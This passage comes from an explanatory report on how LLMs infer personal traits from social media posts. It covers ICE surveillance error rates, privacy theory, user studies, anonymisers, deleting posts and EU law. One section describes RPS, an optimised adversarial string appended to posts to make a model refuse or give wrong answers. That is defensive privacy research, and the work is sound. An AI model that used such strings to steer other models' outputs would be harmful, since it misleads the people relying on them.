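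An error rate of 1% may also be optimistic. Most of the LLMs that Inoshita and colleagues tested labeled comments as disapproving far more often than people did. Detecting threats is a different task, but it also depends on tone and context.

Counting negative posts makes the problem worse, even if the software scores tone perfectly. Suppose 50,000 of the million accounts criticise the agency, including all 100 that pose a threat. If the agency flags every critic, only 0.2% of the accounts it flags will pose a threat.

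Repeated checks produce more errors. If the software checked every account daily and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 26% of harmless users at least once in 30 days. In practice, it tends to misjudge the same people, such as those who joke about violence or quote song lyrics. Fewer people would then be wrongly flagged, but some would be flagged repeatedly, and an analyst could easily mistake those flags for a pattern of threatening behaviour.

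Narrowing the search is more effective. Suppose the agency checks only the 10,000 accounts that have named one of its officers, and 50 of the 100 real threats are among them. With the same error rates, the software correctly flags 45 accounts and wrongly flags about 100, so precision is 31%. But the agency never checks the other 50 threats.

### What a human check changes, and what it costs

The usual safeguard is to have a person review each flag before anyone acts on it. Suppose, again using invented figures, that a reviewer recognises 90% of the real threats and clears 95% of the false alarms, and that each check takes ten minutes. The table also shows the results if a second reviewer, who is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, checks the flags the first one kept.

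| Stage | Real threats still flagged | Harmless people still flagged | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | None |
| After one reviewer | 81 | 500 | 14% | 1,682 hours |
| After two reviewers | 73 | 25 | 74% | 97 more hours |

One reviewer removes most false alarms, but six out of seven of the people still flagged are harmless. The second reviewer improves precision with far less work, because the first has already cleared most of the flags. Each review also misses some real threats. The software missed 10 of the original 100, and the two reviews raise the number missed to 27.

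ICE's earlier contract with Barbaricum gives a rough idea of the cost. The company billed an average of $122 an hour in 2020 and $280 an hour in 2023, according to HigherGov. These rates cover all the work on the contract, so they may not be right for simple checks. At those rates, the first review would cost between $205,000 and $471,000, and the second between $12,000 and $27,000. The first would take 43% of the hours Barbaricum billed in 2023.

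If the software produced 10,089 flags every day, a team of 15 people working eight hours each would have 43 seconds per flag. That may be enough to dismiss an obvious joke, but not to read the earlier conversation or find out whether the person was quoting someone. In an October 2025 draft, ICE (2025) proposed tight deadlines for a separate programme, in which analysts would use databases and social media to locate people it wants to arrest. Analysts would have at most one hour for each high-priority case, according to Reader Supported News' *ICE Building Social Media Surveillance Team to Hunt People Down*.

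The table also assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently, which is too optimistic. A post that misleads one reviewer will often mislead another, since both see the same words and lack the same context. Suppose half of the 500 remaining false alarms would mislead any reviewer. After the second check, about 262 harmless people would still be flagged instead of 25, and precision would be 22% instead of 74%. A reviewer who can see the whole conversation would help more than one who sees only the flagged post again.

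People also search less carefully when what they are looking for is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Reading posts is a different task, but the first reviewer in the example is also looking for something rare, since fewer than one flag in 100 is real. With a miss rate of 30%, that reviewer would keep only 63 of the 90 real threats.

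How much precision an agency needs depends on what it does after flagging someone. When lives are at stake, a precision of 1% might be acceptable if an analyst just spends ten minutes reading each flagged person's public posts. But if agents turn up at the person's home or workplace, even at 74% precision about one visit in four goes to the wrong person.

### How a wrong label spreads

Suppose software labels Wendy an opponent of the Fenner Street closure because she reposted the traders' headline, and the council puts her on a list of opponents. The police ask for the list before a public meeting and copy it into their own records. Wendy then persuades the council to correct its list. The police copy still lists her as an opponent but doesn't mention the repost, so nobody reading it can tell that the label was a guess or what it was based on.

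Copies can also look like extra evidence. In the example with a million accounts, one flag means a 0.9% chance that a person is a real threat. If a second, independent system with the same accuracy also flagged them, the calculation would be:

odds = (90 / 9,999) × (0.90 / 0.01) = 0.81

probability = 0.81 / (1 + 0.81) = 45%

But if the second file copied its label from the first, the chance is still 0.9%. An analyst who finds the same label in both files and doesn't know it was copied could overestimate the risk by a factor of about 50.

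Recent ICE contracts create opportunities for this by calling for contractors to locate people labelled as "extremists", compile reports on them and compare the information with government databases, according to *Journal* reporting quoted in Techdirt's *The Fake Free Speech President Has Unleashed ICE On Its Critics*. Gonyea told the *Journal* that the agents' file on her included what looked like a photo taken at airport security. Kiowa County Press' *How ICE’s plan to monitor social media 24/7 threatens privacy* warns that social media content can now be stored alongside location and biometric data in a system built by the software company Palantir.

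A label can also lead to closer monitoring. In its 2024 request, ICE asked for continued monitoring after "previous adverse findings". Someone the software had wrongly flagged would then have more posts checked, and each check could raise another false alarm. ICE also wanted to know who else might be linked to a threat, so one person's wrong label could bring their friends under suspicion.

Deleting the original post may not help, because ICE's contractors take screenshots, and it can make a mistake harder to disprove. Deleted Instagram posts may disappear from a user's own records after 30 days. The agents approached Gonyea more than five months after the alleged post, so if it never existed, she has no simple way to prove that.

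Organisations can make wrong labels easier to correct by storing each one with the original post, its date, the exact target, and whether a person or a program assigned it. They would also need a record of everyone who received a copy, so that they could pass on any correction. An expiry date would help with labels that nobody challenges, which are probably the majority, since people can't dispute a label they don't know about.

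## Why inference from public posts affects privacy, and what limits it

Wendy published her posts for anyone to read. If an advertiser or a council uses them to work out how she votes, that doesn't obviously invade her privacy, because no one has opened her letters or broken into her phone.

### The argument that public posts carry no privacy interest

In 2014 Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in the UK and Ireland, launched an app called Radar. Twitter users could sign up to have it check the public tweets of everyone they followed and alert them if someone seemed to be in distress. The charity didn't tell the people whose tweets it checked or ask for their consent. It said that all the data was public, "so user privacy is not an issue". Users started a petition against the app, and the charity withdrew it nine days after the launch.

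Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, compare the charity's reasoning to an argument by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. According to Thomson, the owner of a picture has a right that others not look at it, but waives that right by inviting people to look, or even by carelessly leaving the picture where others can hardly avoid seeing it. Thomson did not discuss inference, but Rumbold and Wilson note that her argument seems to apply to it too. If you show people a photo of yourself at school, they may also work out which school it was and whether you were happy there.

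Mainz (2022) argues in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* that anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. Suppose Tim knows what car Jones drives, because Jones wants him to, and also knows that owners of pickup trucks tend to vote Republican. It would be strange to say that Tim must forget one of these facts to avoid guessing how Jones votes.

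This principle covers only the inference itself, so Tim could still wrong Jones by acting on his guess, for example by refusing him a job. Mainz also accepts that the principle may not apply if someone asks for harmless-looking facts while hiding what they reveal together, because that person may have obtained the facts by deception. A platform whose users do not know what it can infer from their posts might fall under this exception.

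### What inference, compilation and a new setting change

Rumbold and Wilson argue that people can waive their right to privacy, but not by accident. On their view, if someone didn't know that others could infer a fact from their posts, and wouldn't have wanted it to be public, the fact stays protected even though the posts do not. Suppose Wendy has posted publicly about growing tomatoes on her balcony but has never told anyone how she votes. Software that guesses her vote from those posts may create the first record of it.

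Mainz objects that people sometimes can't help drawing a conclusion from what they know, so a duty not to infer may be impossible to follow. This objection is persuasive for a neighbour who happens to read Wendy's posts, but much less so for a company, which can easily choose not to run software on a million accounts.

Rumbold and Wilson's view protects people because they don't know what others can infer about them, so it seems to protect them less as they learn more. Someone who understands the risk and posts anyway has arguably accepted it.

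Combining facts about a person can reveal more than the facts do separately, even without sophisticated inference. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (1998) argued that people have a privacy interest even in public, and that the threat often comes from analysing information they willingly shared. A passenger on the number 9 bus may learn one thing about Wendy and soon forget it, but someone who combines her bus route, her balcony, her job and her sister's marathon can probably identify her. Harvard Magazine's *The erosion of privacy in the Internet era* describes the legal scholar Daniel Solove's list of 16 privacy harms, which treats aggregating information as a separate harm from collecting or disclosing it.

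Combining the facts in an unnamed account's posts can reveal its owner's identity, which isn't among those facts. The identity could therefore be private even if, as a defender of Thomson's view could reply, a list of facts can't be private when no single fact in it is. LLMs have made combining the facts much cheaper.

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposes judging each flow of information by the norms of the setting it comes from. Some norms concern which information is appropriate. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of patients, who expect to discuss their physical condition with a doctor but not their salary. Other norms concern who may pass the information on, and to whom. Bit by Bit's *Privacy* gives the example of a doctor who shares health records with another doctor, which many people would accept, or sells them to a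 marketing company, which they wouldn't, because the sale breaks the norms even though the records are equally secret in both cases.

Applying the theory means describing who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. The table lists these details for Wendy's repost of the traders' headline, which led software to label her an opponent of the Fenner Street closure.

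| Part of the flow | When Wendy reposts the headline | When the council passes its list to the police |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Wendy | Wendy |
| Sender | Wendy | The council |
| Recipient | Her followers and anyone browsing | The police |
| Information | A headline she found ridiculous | A label saying she opposes the closure |
| Terms | Open conversation about the town | Copying without her knowledge |

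Only the subject is the same in both columns. Calling the repost "public" describes the middle column and says nothing about the last one.

The theory is harder to apply where norms are unsettled, as they often are on a new platform. A company could also profile people for years and then argue that everyone now expects it. Nissenbaum presumes in favour of established norms, but lets a new practice override them if it better serves the purposes of the setting. People can still disagree about those purposes. A company may think its platform is for selling relevant adverts, while Wendy thinks it is for talking to her neighbours.

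### Why a false profile can also harm privacy

If privacy only meant keeping secrets, a wrong guess about someone could never violate it, because the guess reveals nothing true. Mainz takes roughly this position and finds it strange to say that a false belief about someone violates their right to privacy.

Rumbold and Wilson use an account by the philosopher Andrei Marmor that leads to a different answer. Marmor bases the right to privacy on people's interest in reasonable control over how they present themselves to others. Nobody can control this completely, since other people are free to form opinions. But when the police read that Wendy opposes the closure, a program has presented her to them in a way she never chose, and her loss of control is worse because the label is false. Solove's list of privacy harms also includes distortion.

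A person can also lose some privacy by correcting a false profile. Suppose software wrongly infers from someone's posts that they have a drinking problem. To persuade an employer that this is wrong, they may have to reveal that they stopped going to parties because of a different illness, which they had kept private.

### What people expect and accept

Contextual integrity depends on norms, so users' expectations matter. Fiesler and Proferes (2018), in *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics*, surveyed 268 Twitter users. According to the University of Colorado Boulder (2018), 62% did not know that researchers sometimes used tweets, and 43% thought researchers were not allowed to do so without asking. But Twitter stated in its privacy policy that it "broadly and instantly disseminates" users' public information. Users' attitudes depended heavily on who did the research, how they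 did it and what it was about, as Nissenbaum's theory predicts.

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what an LLM could infer from their own chat histories. Each person rated about 12 inferences. Half had caught the person's attention, and the other half were those the software classed as most sensitive. Participants rated 77% of the 215 inferences as accurate.

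The 18 participants were on the whole more curious than upset, and most wanted to know how the software could have reached such conclusions from what they had written. Their average comfort with the inferences was about 4 out of 5, although 14 were uncomfortable with at least one. Intrusive inferences had an average comfort rating of 1.74 when they were surprising and 3.17 when they were not.

The ratings also support the idea that false profiles do harm. Participants were uncomfortable with 15 of the 166 inferences they considered accurate (9%), compared with 22 of the roughly 34 they considered inaccurate (about 65%). In one case, the software had treated details from a job advert as facts about the person who pasted it into the chat. In another, it had inferred a habit from a single request.

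Who would use the inferences mattered too:

| Who would use the inference | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers | 2.58 |
| Other companies' tools that act for the user | 2.34 |

Participants saw the platform as a partner they had chosen to deal with, but they had no such agreement with the others. The study is small, its participants knew a lot about AI, and people who agree to upload their chat history are probably more relaxed about privacy than most. They were also reacting to private chats with a service they wanted to use. People who write public posts have no such relationship with most of those who might profile them, so they may be less accepting of profiling.

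*The Neighborhood*, a study by Yu, Símon and Wilson for the 2026 ICWSM conference, came closer to ordinary social media. The researchers built a mock network on which LLMs played all the other users, and 262 people tried it for at least five minutes, thinking they were only testing a new platform. Afterwards, the researchers told them that an AI model could infer personal traits from what they had done there, and offered each of them a report on themselves. 44 people (17%) declined, and the researchers generated reports for the other 218.

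GPT-4o's guesses matched the recruitment company's records 78% of the time for gender and 43% of the time for age. If the reports used the same age bands as the researchers' preliminary tests, a program that put everyone between 27 and 45 would have been correct about half the time, more often than GPT-4o. Some participants had stated their location in their profiles, and some had deliberately given false details. Participants who had been more active on the site rated the reports as only slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.09.

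Most participants considered themselves very protective of their data. Some were impressed by their report, some were "freaked out", and several were pleased that the model had underestimated their age. Afterward, 56.7% expected to think more carefully about what they do online. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that only a follow-up study could show whether the participants did.

### Self-censorship: what people do and what they say they would do

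People who expect to be profiled may stop posting some of their opinions. *Stop the Chill* (2026), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that sentiment surveillance discourages people from criticising the government, and asks Congress to bar any police force that receives federal money from using it on whole populations. The article contains no measurements of its own.

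The best-known measurements date from 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet activity the US government was monitoring. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell abruptly that June. Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, examined Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. People searched less for terms that raters thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

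These studies recorded what people did, but the evidence that surveillance changed their behavior is mostly the timing of the change. They also measured reading and searching, which people normally do in private. People who post in public already expect an audience, so the effect on posting could be quite different.

Das and Kramer (2013) found in *Self-Censorship on Facebook* that, over 17 days, 71% of 3.9 million users typed at least one post or comment that they did not publish. They did not record what people typed or why they did not publish it. Many users were probably thinking of their friends' reactions or changed their minds, so this figure can't be attributed to surveillance.

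Other evidence is self-reported. In a 2013 survey by the writers' organisation PEN America, 28% of more than 500 US writers said they had cut back on or avoided social media because of surveillance. Nobody checked whether they had, and writers worried about surveillance may have been more likely to respond.

Stated intentions are even weaker evidence. Stoycheff (2016), in *Under Surveillance*, showed 255 people a fictional Facebook post about US air strikes and asked whether they would comment on it or share it. Some first read a reminder that the government monitors online activity. The reminder made people who thought their opinion was unpopular less willing to speak up, especially if they considered the monitoring justified. But participants only said what they would do, as did the 56.7% who told Yu and colleagues that they would be more careful.

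If surveillance silences some critics, it will also make profiles less accurate. A critic who stops mentioning an agency but still posts about gardening will look like someone with no opinion of the agency.

### How well people can judge and hide what they reveal

People can protect themselves by choosing their words only if they know which words reveal something. *Analysis and classification of privacy-sensitive content in social media posts* (2022), which is based on about 10,000 posts that experts labelled as sensitive or not, notes that people who post often underestimate their exposure. It also reports that detecting sensitive posts by their vocabulary doesn't work in realistic conditions, so a list of warning words would help little.

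Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested how well people judge what an LLM can infer from a comment. Each of 240 US adults read four short synthetic comments from SynthPAI. Each comment allowed an LLM to infer one of eight traits, such as occupation or place of birth, and participants rated how likely it was that a model could infer each trait. On average, they recognised the right trait 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random ratings. They did best on location and relationship status and worst on occupation, which only 21% recognised.

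Only 8% of participants recognised all four traits, compared with about 3% expected from random ratings (0.4⁴), so a few people seem to be good at recognising them. Another 14% missed all four, close to the 13% expected from guessing (0.6⁴). Frequent LLM users did no better than others.

The researchers then told participants which trait the model had inferred and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it without changing the meaning. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT succeeded with 50% when given the same information. Rescriber, a tool that detects and removes personal details, found something to change in 78% of the comments. Its changes worked in 24% of those cases when it replaced the details with placeholders and in 12% when it made them more general.

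Small clues were often enough for the model to infer personal details. In a comment about a ghost in Munich's Residenz, ChatGPT changed the building to "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and the model still inferred Munich. One participant changed the building to a "local ghost story spot", turned the monarch into a man and left out "ornate". The model could no longer infer Munich, but readers of that version learn much less about the story.

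Wang and colleagues also classified 124 of the participants' rewrites by approach. Some rewrites used more than one.

| Approach | Share of rewrites using it | Share of those that hid the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 60% | 37% |
| Leaving something out | 33% | 63% |
| Making a detail more general | 19% | 67% |
| Adding ambiguity | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 10% | 58% |

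The last column is useful for comparing the approaches, but it overstates how well they work because the researchers picked roughly equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful rewrites. The 71% for ambiguity is also based on only 14 rewrites, ten of which succeeded. Still, rewording, the most popular approach, was clearly the least effective, because a reworded sentence usually keeps the revealing fact.

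The rewrites that worked differed more from the original than those that failed, but most still scored above 0.9 out of 1 on a similarity measure. That measure compares words, so a rewrite can score high even if it loses the one detail that made the comment worth posting.

Hiding a trait would be harder in real life. Nobody tells Wendy which trait a stranger will try to infer, and she can't treat each post separately. If three of her posts each reveal her job, and each rewrite has a 28% chance of hiding it, the chance that all three work is 0.28³, or about 2%. If ChatGPT does the rewriting, with a 50% chance per post, it is 12.5%. Both figures assume that the rewrites succeed or fail independently. She would also have to spend time on every post, though most will probably never interest anyone.

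### Automatic anonymisers

Software can do the rewriting. The simplest tools mask names, places and other recognisable details, but this leaves most of the clues in place. GPT-4 still inferred 56% to 62% of traits from text masked by a Microsoft tool, according to an earlier test cited in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026).

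Better anonymisers use an LLM to guess the author's traits, rewrite the text to hide them, and repeat. TRACE, a method by Yan and colleagues, adds two kinds of guidance to this loop: the words that one model weights most heavily before it guesses, and another model's step-by-step explanation of how the text supports the guess. It then rewrites the words and passages these identify. The loop runs for at most five rounds and stops earlier if the guess has low confidence.

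The table shows how often models inferred the correct trait from text that GPT-4o had rewritten. The older anonymiser uses the same loop without the extra guidance.

| Text | Model guessing | No protection | Older anonymiser | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic comments | GPT-4o | 71.2% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| SynthPAI | GPT-4o | 70.6% | 41.9% | 33.9% |
| Real Reddit text | GPT-4o | 78.6% | 41.4% | 30.0% |
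| Real Reddit text | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.9% | 42.9% | 32.9% |

Both anonymisers greatly reduced accuracy, and TRACE did better on three of the four rows. The Reddit test probably covered only about 70 traits, since all of its percentages are multiples of 1/70. The difference between the two methods for GPT-4o may therefore be only eight traits. The models that did the guessing are no longer the newest, and stronger ones may find clues that these missed.

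The protection varied by trait. When a small Llama model guessed the traits, TRACE reduced its accuracy from 74% to 7% for location and from 84% to 15% for place of birth, but only from 51% to 41% for income. Accuracy for gender fell from 79% to 53%, which is close to chance for a choice between two options, so no rewrite could be expected to lower it much further.

The main drawback is that the rewritten posts lose some of their meaning. In one post, "a bloke in Montreal" wrote about loving "Bond and those Connery movies". TRACE changed the films to "those famous movies and the classics" and the writer to "a person in a city". Someone who wanted to talk about James Bond would have little reason to post that version. An LLM scored the rewrites on how well they kept the meaning and stayed readable, giving TRACE 81% to 87% and the older anonymiser 88% to 92%.

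In the same example, the model correctly guessed that the author was male before the rewrite, but guessed female afterward. This counts as a success in the test because the rewrite hid the author's gender. But it also replaced an accurate profile with a false one, which matters to people who care how others see them.

### Text that makes a model refuse

Yan and colleagues also tried to stop models from guessing at all. Their method, RPS, leaves the post unchanged and adds a short string of text designed to make the model refuse. A program starts with a hand-written string, swaps in random pieces of the model's vocabulary, and keeps each change that raises this score:

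score = log P(answer starts with "I") + β × log P(next word signals a refusal)

The constant β sets how much the next word counts. The refusal words include "cannot" and "apologize". The program may try thousands of changes for one post, but a string that works on one post often works on others.

On the synthetic comments, adding this text reduced accuracy from 53.7% to 1.7% for one Llama model and from 57.1% to zero for another. A profiler who guessed at random whenever the model refused would succeed about 14% of the time. A profiler who suspects the text has been added can also have another model remove anything odd-looking first, which raised accuracy to 23.6% and 33.9% for the two models. Both figures are still well below the unprotected levels, but the protection is near-perfect only against someone who doesn't know about it.

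The search needs the model's internal probabilities, so the researchers could run it only on open models and reported no RPS results for GPT-4o or Gemini. Some models, such as Qwen, also started to refuse but then guessed anyway. For those, the researchers searched for text that pushes the model towards a wrong answer. This reduced Qwen's accuracy from 57.5% to 10.3%, but it means creating false profiles on purpose. The added text contains random pieces of vocabulary, so it probably looks like nonsense to readers at the end of every post.

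Model providers could make such tricks unnecessary by training their models to refuse to profile people. Yan and colleagues note that models don't normally refuse, since a request to guess someone's age or job looks harmless. Widespread refusals would also block people who want to know what their own posts reveal, as the participants in the mock network did. A determined profiler could switch to an open model, since even small ones can infer political alignment, or to an ordinary trained classifier, which processes any post it is given.

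### Deleting the posts that reveal most

Deleting a post takes less skill than rewriting it, if the writer knows which one to delete. Khan and colleagues tested this with GraphProfiler, their software that cites the posts behind each guess. They took 30 Reddit users and 30 invented SynthPAI users whose traits the software had inferred correctly, deleted the cited posts, and reran it from scratch on the remaining posts. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random posts from the same histories.

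| Posts deleted | Reddit users: traits still inferred | SynthPAI users: traits still inferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Random posts | 88.3% | 80.9% |
| Cited posts | 73.3% | 66.4% |

The first row shows 100% because the researchers had selected correct guesses. Some of those guesses were probably lucky, and the software might have missed them on a second run even with no posts deleted. Random deletion is therefore the fairer comparison. Compared with it, choosing the right posts to delete made a difference of about 15 percentage points in both groups. The Reddit percentages suggest a total of about 60 inferences, in which case the difference there is nine inferences.

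Deleting the cited posts removes little content, because they are a small part of a long history. For the Reddit users, the remaining text was 97% similar to the original on a standard measure. Shorter histories lose more, and the figure for the invented users was 91%. But almost three quarters of the Reddit users' traits could still be inferred, because long histories contain other clues to the same facts. Khan and colleagues suggest repeating the process, analysing the history again after each round. The invented users' location, place of birth and income became much harder to infer, while their education and relationship status were less affected.

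To find the risky posts, a person has to let profiling software read their whole posting history, and in this test the software sent it to a commercial LLM. A stranger could use the same software to profile that person.

Deleting a post also removes only the copies that its author controls. When Yu and colleagues tried to download posts from an older Reddit dataset, they found that users had deleted some of them, but anyone who had downloaded those posts earlier would still have them. Lab Manager's *The Data Debacle* reports that many of the Twitter users in Fiesler and Proferes' survey were surprised that researchers might use tweets after their authors had deleted them. Quoting a post creates further copies. Fiesler and Proferes describe a journalist who searched for a tweet quoted in a research paper, found its author, and contacted them about a study they had never heard of.

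Making an account private prevents strangers from collecting new posts, and the user can keep writing the same things, but fewer people will see them. Wendy could no longer answer a shopkeeper who doesn't follow her, or help persuade the town that the street closure is a good idea.

### Limits on access to posts

Platforms can make posts harder to collect in bulk. In 2016, Twitter, Facebook and Instagram stopped supplying data to Geofeedia, a company that had marketed its software to police as a way to monitor protests. In 2023, Twitter ended free access to the interface that lets software download its posts, and Reddit began charging heavy users of its equivalent interface. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to follow public posts.

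There is little evidence on how far these limits have reduced profiling. They probably discourage people who want to check millions of accounts at low cost, but they do much less to stop someone interested in one person, who can read that person's posts in a browser. Even a suspended account can reveal something about its owner if the name and picture stay visible. Limits also can't protect data that has already left the platform. By 2015 Facebook had restricted apps' access to information about users' friends, but the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already obtained data on up to 87 million people.

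Charging for data access keeps out people who can't pay, but they aren't necessarily the ones who would do the most harm. A university group studying how often profiling software makes mistakes may lose access, while a government contractor with a budget of millions can keep buying data. The platform still has every post, so it can profile its users whatever limits it sets for outsiders.

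## What the law allows in the European Union and the United States

Suppose a company runs software on public posts and estimates that Wendy, who has never posted about how she votes, is 72% likely to vote Green. It sells the estimate to an employer, a political party and a government agency. The company would probably be breaking the law if Wendy lived in Dublin, whereas if she lived in Sacramento it would mostly have to tell her what it had inferred, and stop selling it, if she asked.

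### Whether the company may profile her in the EU

A company that uses text mining to estimate someone's traits from their posts is profiling them under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even if the estimate is wrong. Public posts are still personal data. The GDPR also binds companies outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people inside it, although regulators may find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the EU.

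The company needs one of six legal bases to use Wendy's data. Since she has never dealt with it, only two are realistic: her consent, or a "legitimate interest" that her own interests and rights do not outweigh. The EU's Court of Justice accepts that making money can be a legitimate interest. But in 2023 it ruled that Meta could not rely on this basis to personalise adverts on Facebook, because users would not reasonably expect it without their consent (case C-252/21). A company Wendy has never heard of has an even weaker claim than Meta had.

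The company must also tell Wendy that it holds data about her, normally within a month, unless this would take disproportionate effort. In 2019 the Polish regulator penalised Bisnode, which had taken the details of millions of business owners from public registers, for informing only the roughly 90,000 whose email addresses it had. More than 12,000 of those people objected to the use of their data.

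### Political views that nobody stated

Political views have extra protection. Article 9 of the GDPR, which Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* quotes, prohibits processing data "revealing" political opinions, religious beliefs, ethnic origin or trade union membership, and data about health or sex life, with exceptions such as explicit consent.

In August 2022, the Court of Justice rejected an argument similar to the company's best one, which is that Wendy's posts about tomatoes reveal no political opinion because they do not state one. The case, C-184/20, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required some people in publicly funded jobs to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, and one man's would have named his partner. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that a partner's name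 can indicate someone's sexual orientation, so the Court applied Article 9 to data "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive facts. Mondaq's *CJEU scope of special category personal data* notes that this includes facts that someone has to work out by deduction or by combining sources, which is what profiling software does.

Two later judgments make the rule stricter. In C-252/21, the Court said that the prohibition applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the company wasn't looking for it. So the company can't escape Article 9 by showing that Wendy actually votes for someone else. In the 2024 *Lindenapotheke* case, the Court treated customers' orders from an online pharmacy as health data. Brooks, in *May you inadvertently be processing special category data*, stresses that the seller's intentions made no difference.

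Lawyers have objected that almost any data can reveal something sensitive. A surname may suggest ethnic origin, and a shopping list an illness. JD Supra's *Is everything sensitive data* describes a contributor's scepticism that the category could be so wide. The objection has some force for a shop that happens to hold revealing data, but little for a company that deliberately sorts people by their political views.

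### When a person has "manifestly made public" the data

Article 9 has an exception for sensitive data that the person has "manifestly made public". If Wendy writes "I voted Green" on an open account, the company can probably use that statement without her explicit consent. It would still need an ordinary legal basis under Article 6, because sensitive data require a basis under both articles (Matheson, *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*).

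The Court of Justice reads the exception narrowly. In C-252/21 it required a clear, deliberate choice to make the data accessible to the general public. Visiting a political party's website doesn't count. Pressing "like" or "share" counts only if the user has knowingly chosen settings that let an unlimited number of people see it.

In October 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case between the privacy campaigner Max Schrems and Meta (C-446/21). Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion in Vienna, and Meta had shown him adverts that seemed to target gay men. The Court accepted that he might have manifestly made his orientation public, but ruled that this did not allow Meta to collect other data about it from outside websites and apps and analyse them to personalise adverts. It also ruled that a platform may not use all the personal data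 it holds for advertising without limits on time or type of data.

These judgments do not completely settle Wendy's case, because Meta's other data were not public, whereas the company in her case used only posts she published herself. It could argue that anything deducible from public statements is also public. The better reading is that Wendy made her posts about tomatoes public, but not how she votes. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, support this reading. Under them, one factor in deciding whether someone has manifestly made sensitive data public is whether that person published the data or someone else inferred them.

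### What Wendy can demand in the EU

Once Wendy knows about the company, she can ask for a copy of her data. In January 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice decided that a company must normally name the buyers of the data if asked, not just describe them as "advertisers". She can also have inaccurate data corrected, and the company must then tell everyone who received the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This could help correct wrong labels that have spread to other files.

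Wendy can also object to the profiling. If it is for direct marketing, the company must stop. Otherwise, the company may continue only if it has compelling reasons that override her interests. EU rules that took effect in October 2025 also ban the political party from using sensitive data to profile people for targeted political adverts online.

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions that software makes alone and that affect them significantly, such as an automatic rejection for a job. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the person consents or when a law authorises them. If the exception is contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A company that profiles job applicants may not be able to avoid Article 22 by saying that the employer made the decision. In 2023 the EU Court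 of Justice ruled that when SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to banks, produces a score, this is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

### What the AI Act prohibits

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, bans some uses of AI outright, and the original bans have applied since February 2025. One bans inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, but the ban itself does not repeat the word "biometric", which leaves some room for argument about whether it covers text. The European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, limit the ban to biometric data and exclude sentiment analysis of written text. Under this interpretation, the ban could cover an employer that infers emotions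 from the rhythm of employees' typing, but not one that scores the mood of their posts.

The Act also bans some software that sorts people by their political opinions, but again only if it uses biometric data, such as photos of faces. The company's software analyzes text, so this ban doesn't apply either.

The ban on social scoring is more relevant, because it covers scores based on people's behaviour or inferred characteristics, whatever the data. It applies when a score leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or takes place in an unrelated setting. For example, a landlord who refused Wendy a flat because of a score for her posts about the street closure might break the ban. Another provision bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Police could still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective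 facts linked to a crime.

The Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk and allows it under conditions such as human oversight. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a package to simplify the Act. According to the Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the package keeps the main provisions. EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber in New York, likewise finds the system of risk categories intact. However, the campaign group EDRi complains in *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) that the package weakened the Act before important safeguards had fully applied.

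### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in another part of the same reform, the Digital Omnibus. These changes are not yet law. Member state governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that final negotiations cannot begin until Parliament agrees its own position. By early December, talks in Parliament had paused because of divisions within its largest group, the European People's Party, according to *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv.

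One dispute is over what counts as personal data. Under the Commission's proposal, information about a person would not be personal data for a company that couldn't reasonably identify them, even if someone else could. A company might then have argued that a profile attached only to a pseudonym fell outside the GDPR. White reports that the member states rejected this. Their June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would treat sharing pseudonymised data as processing personal data if the recipient might be able to identify the person. This matters more now that LLMs can identify some anonymous users for a few dollars each.

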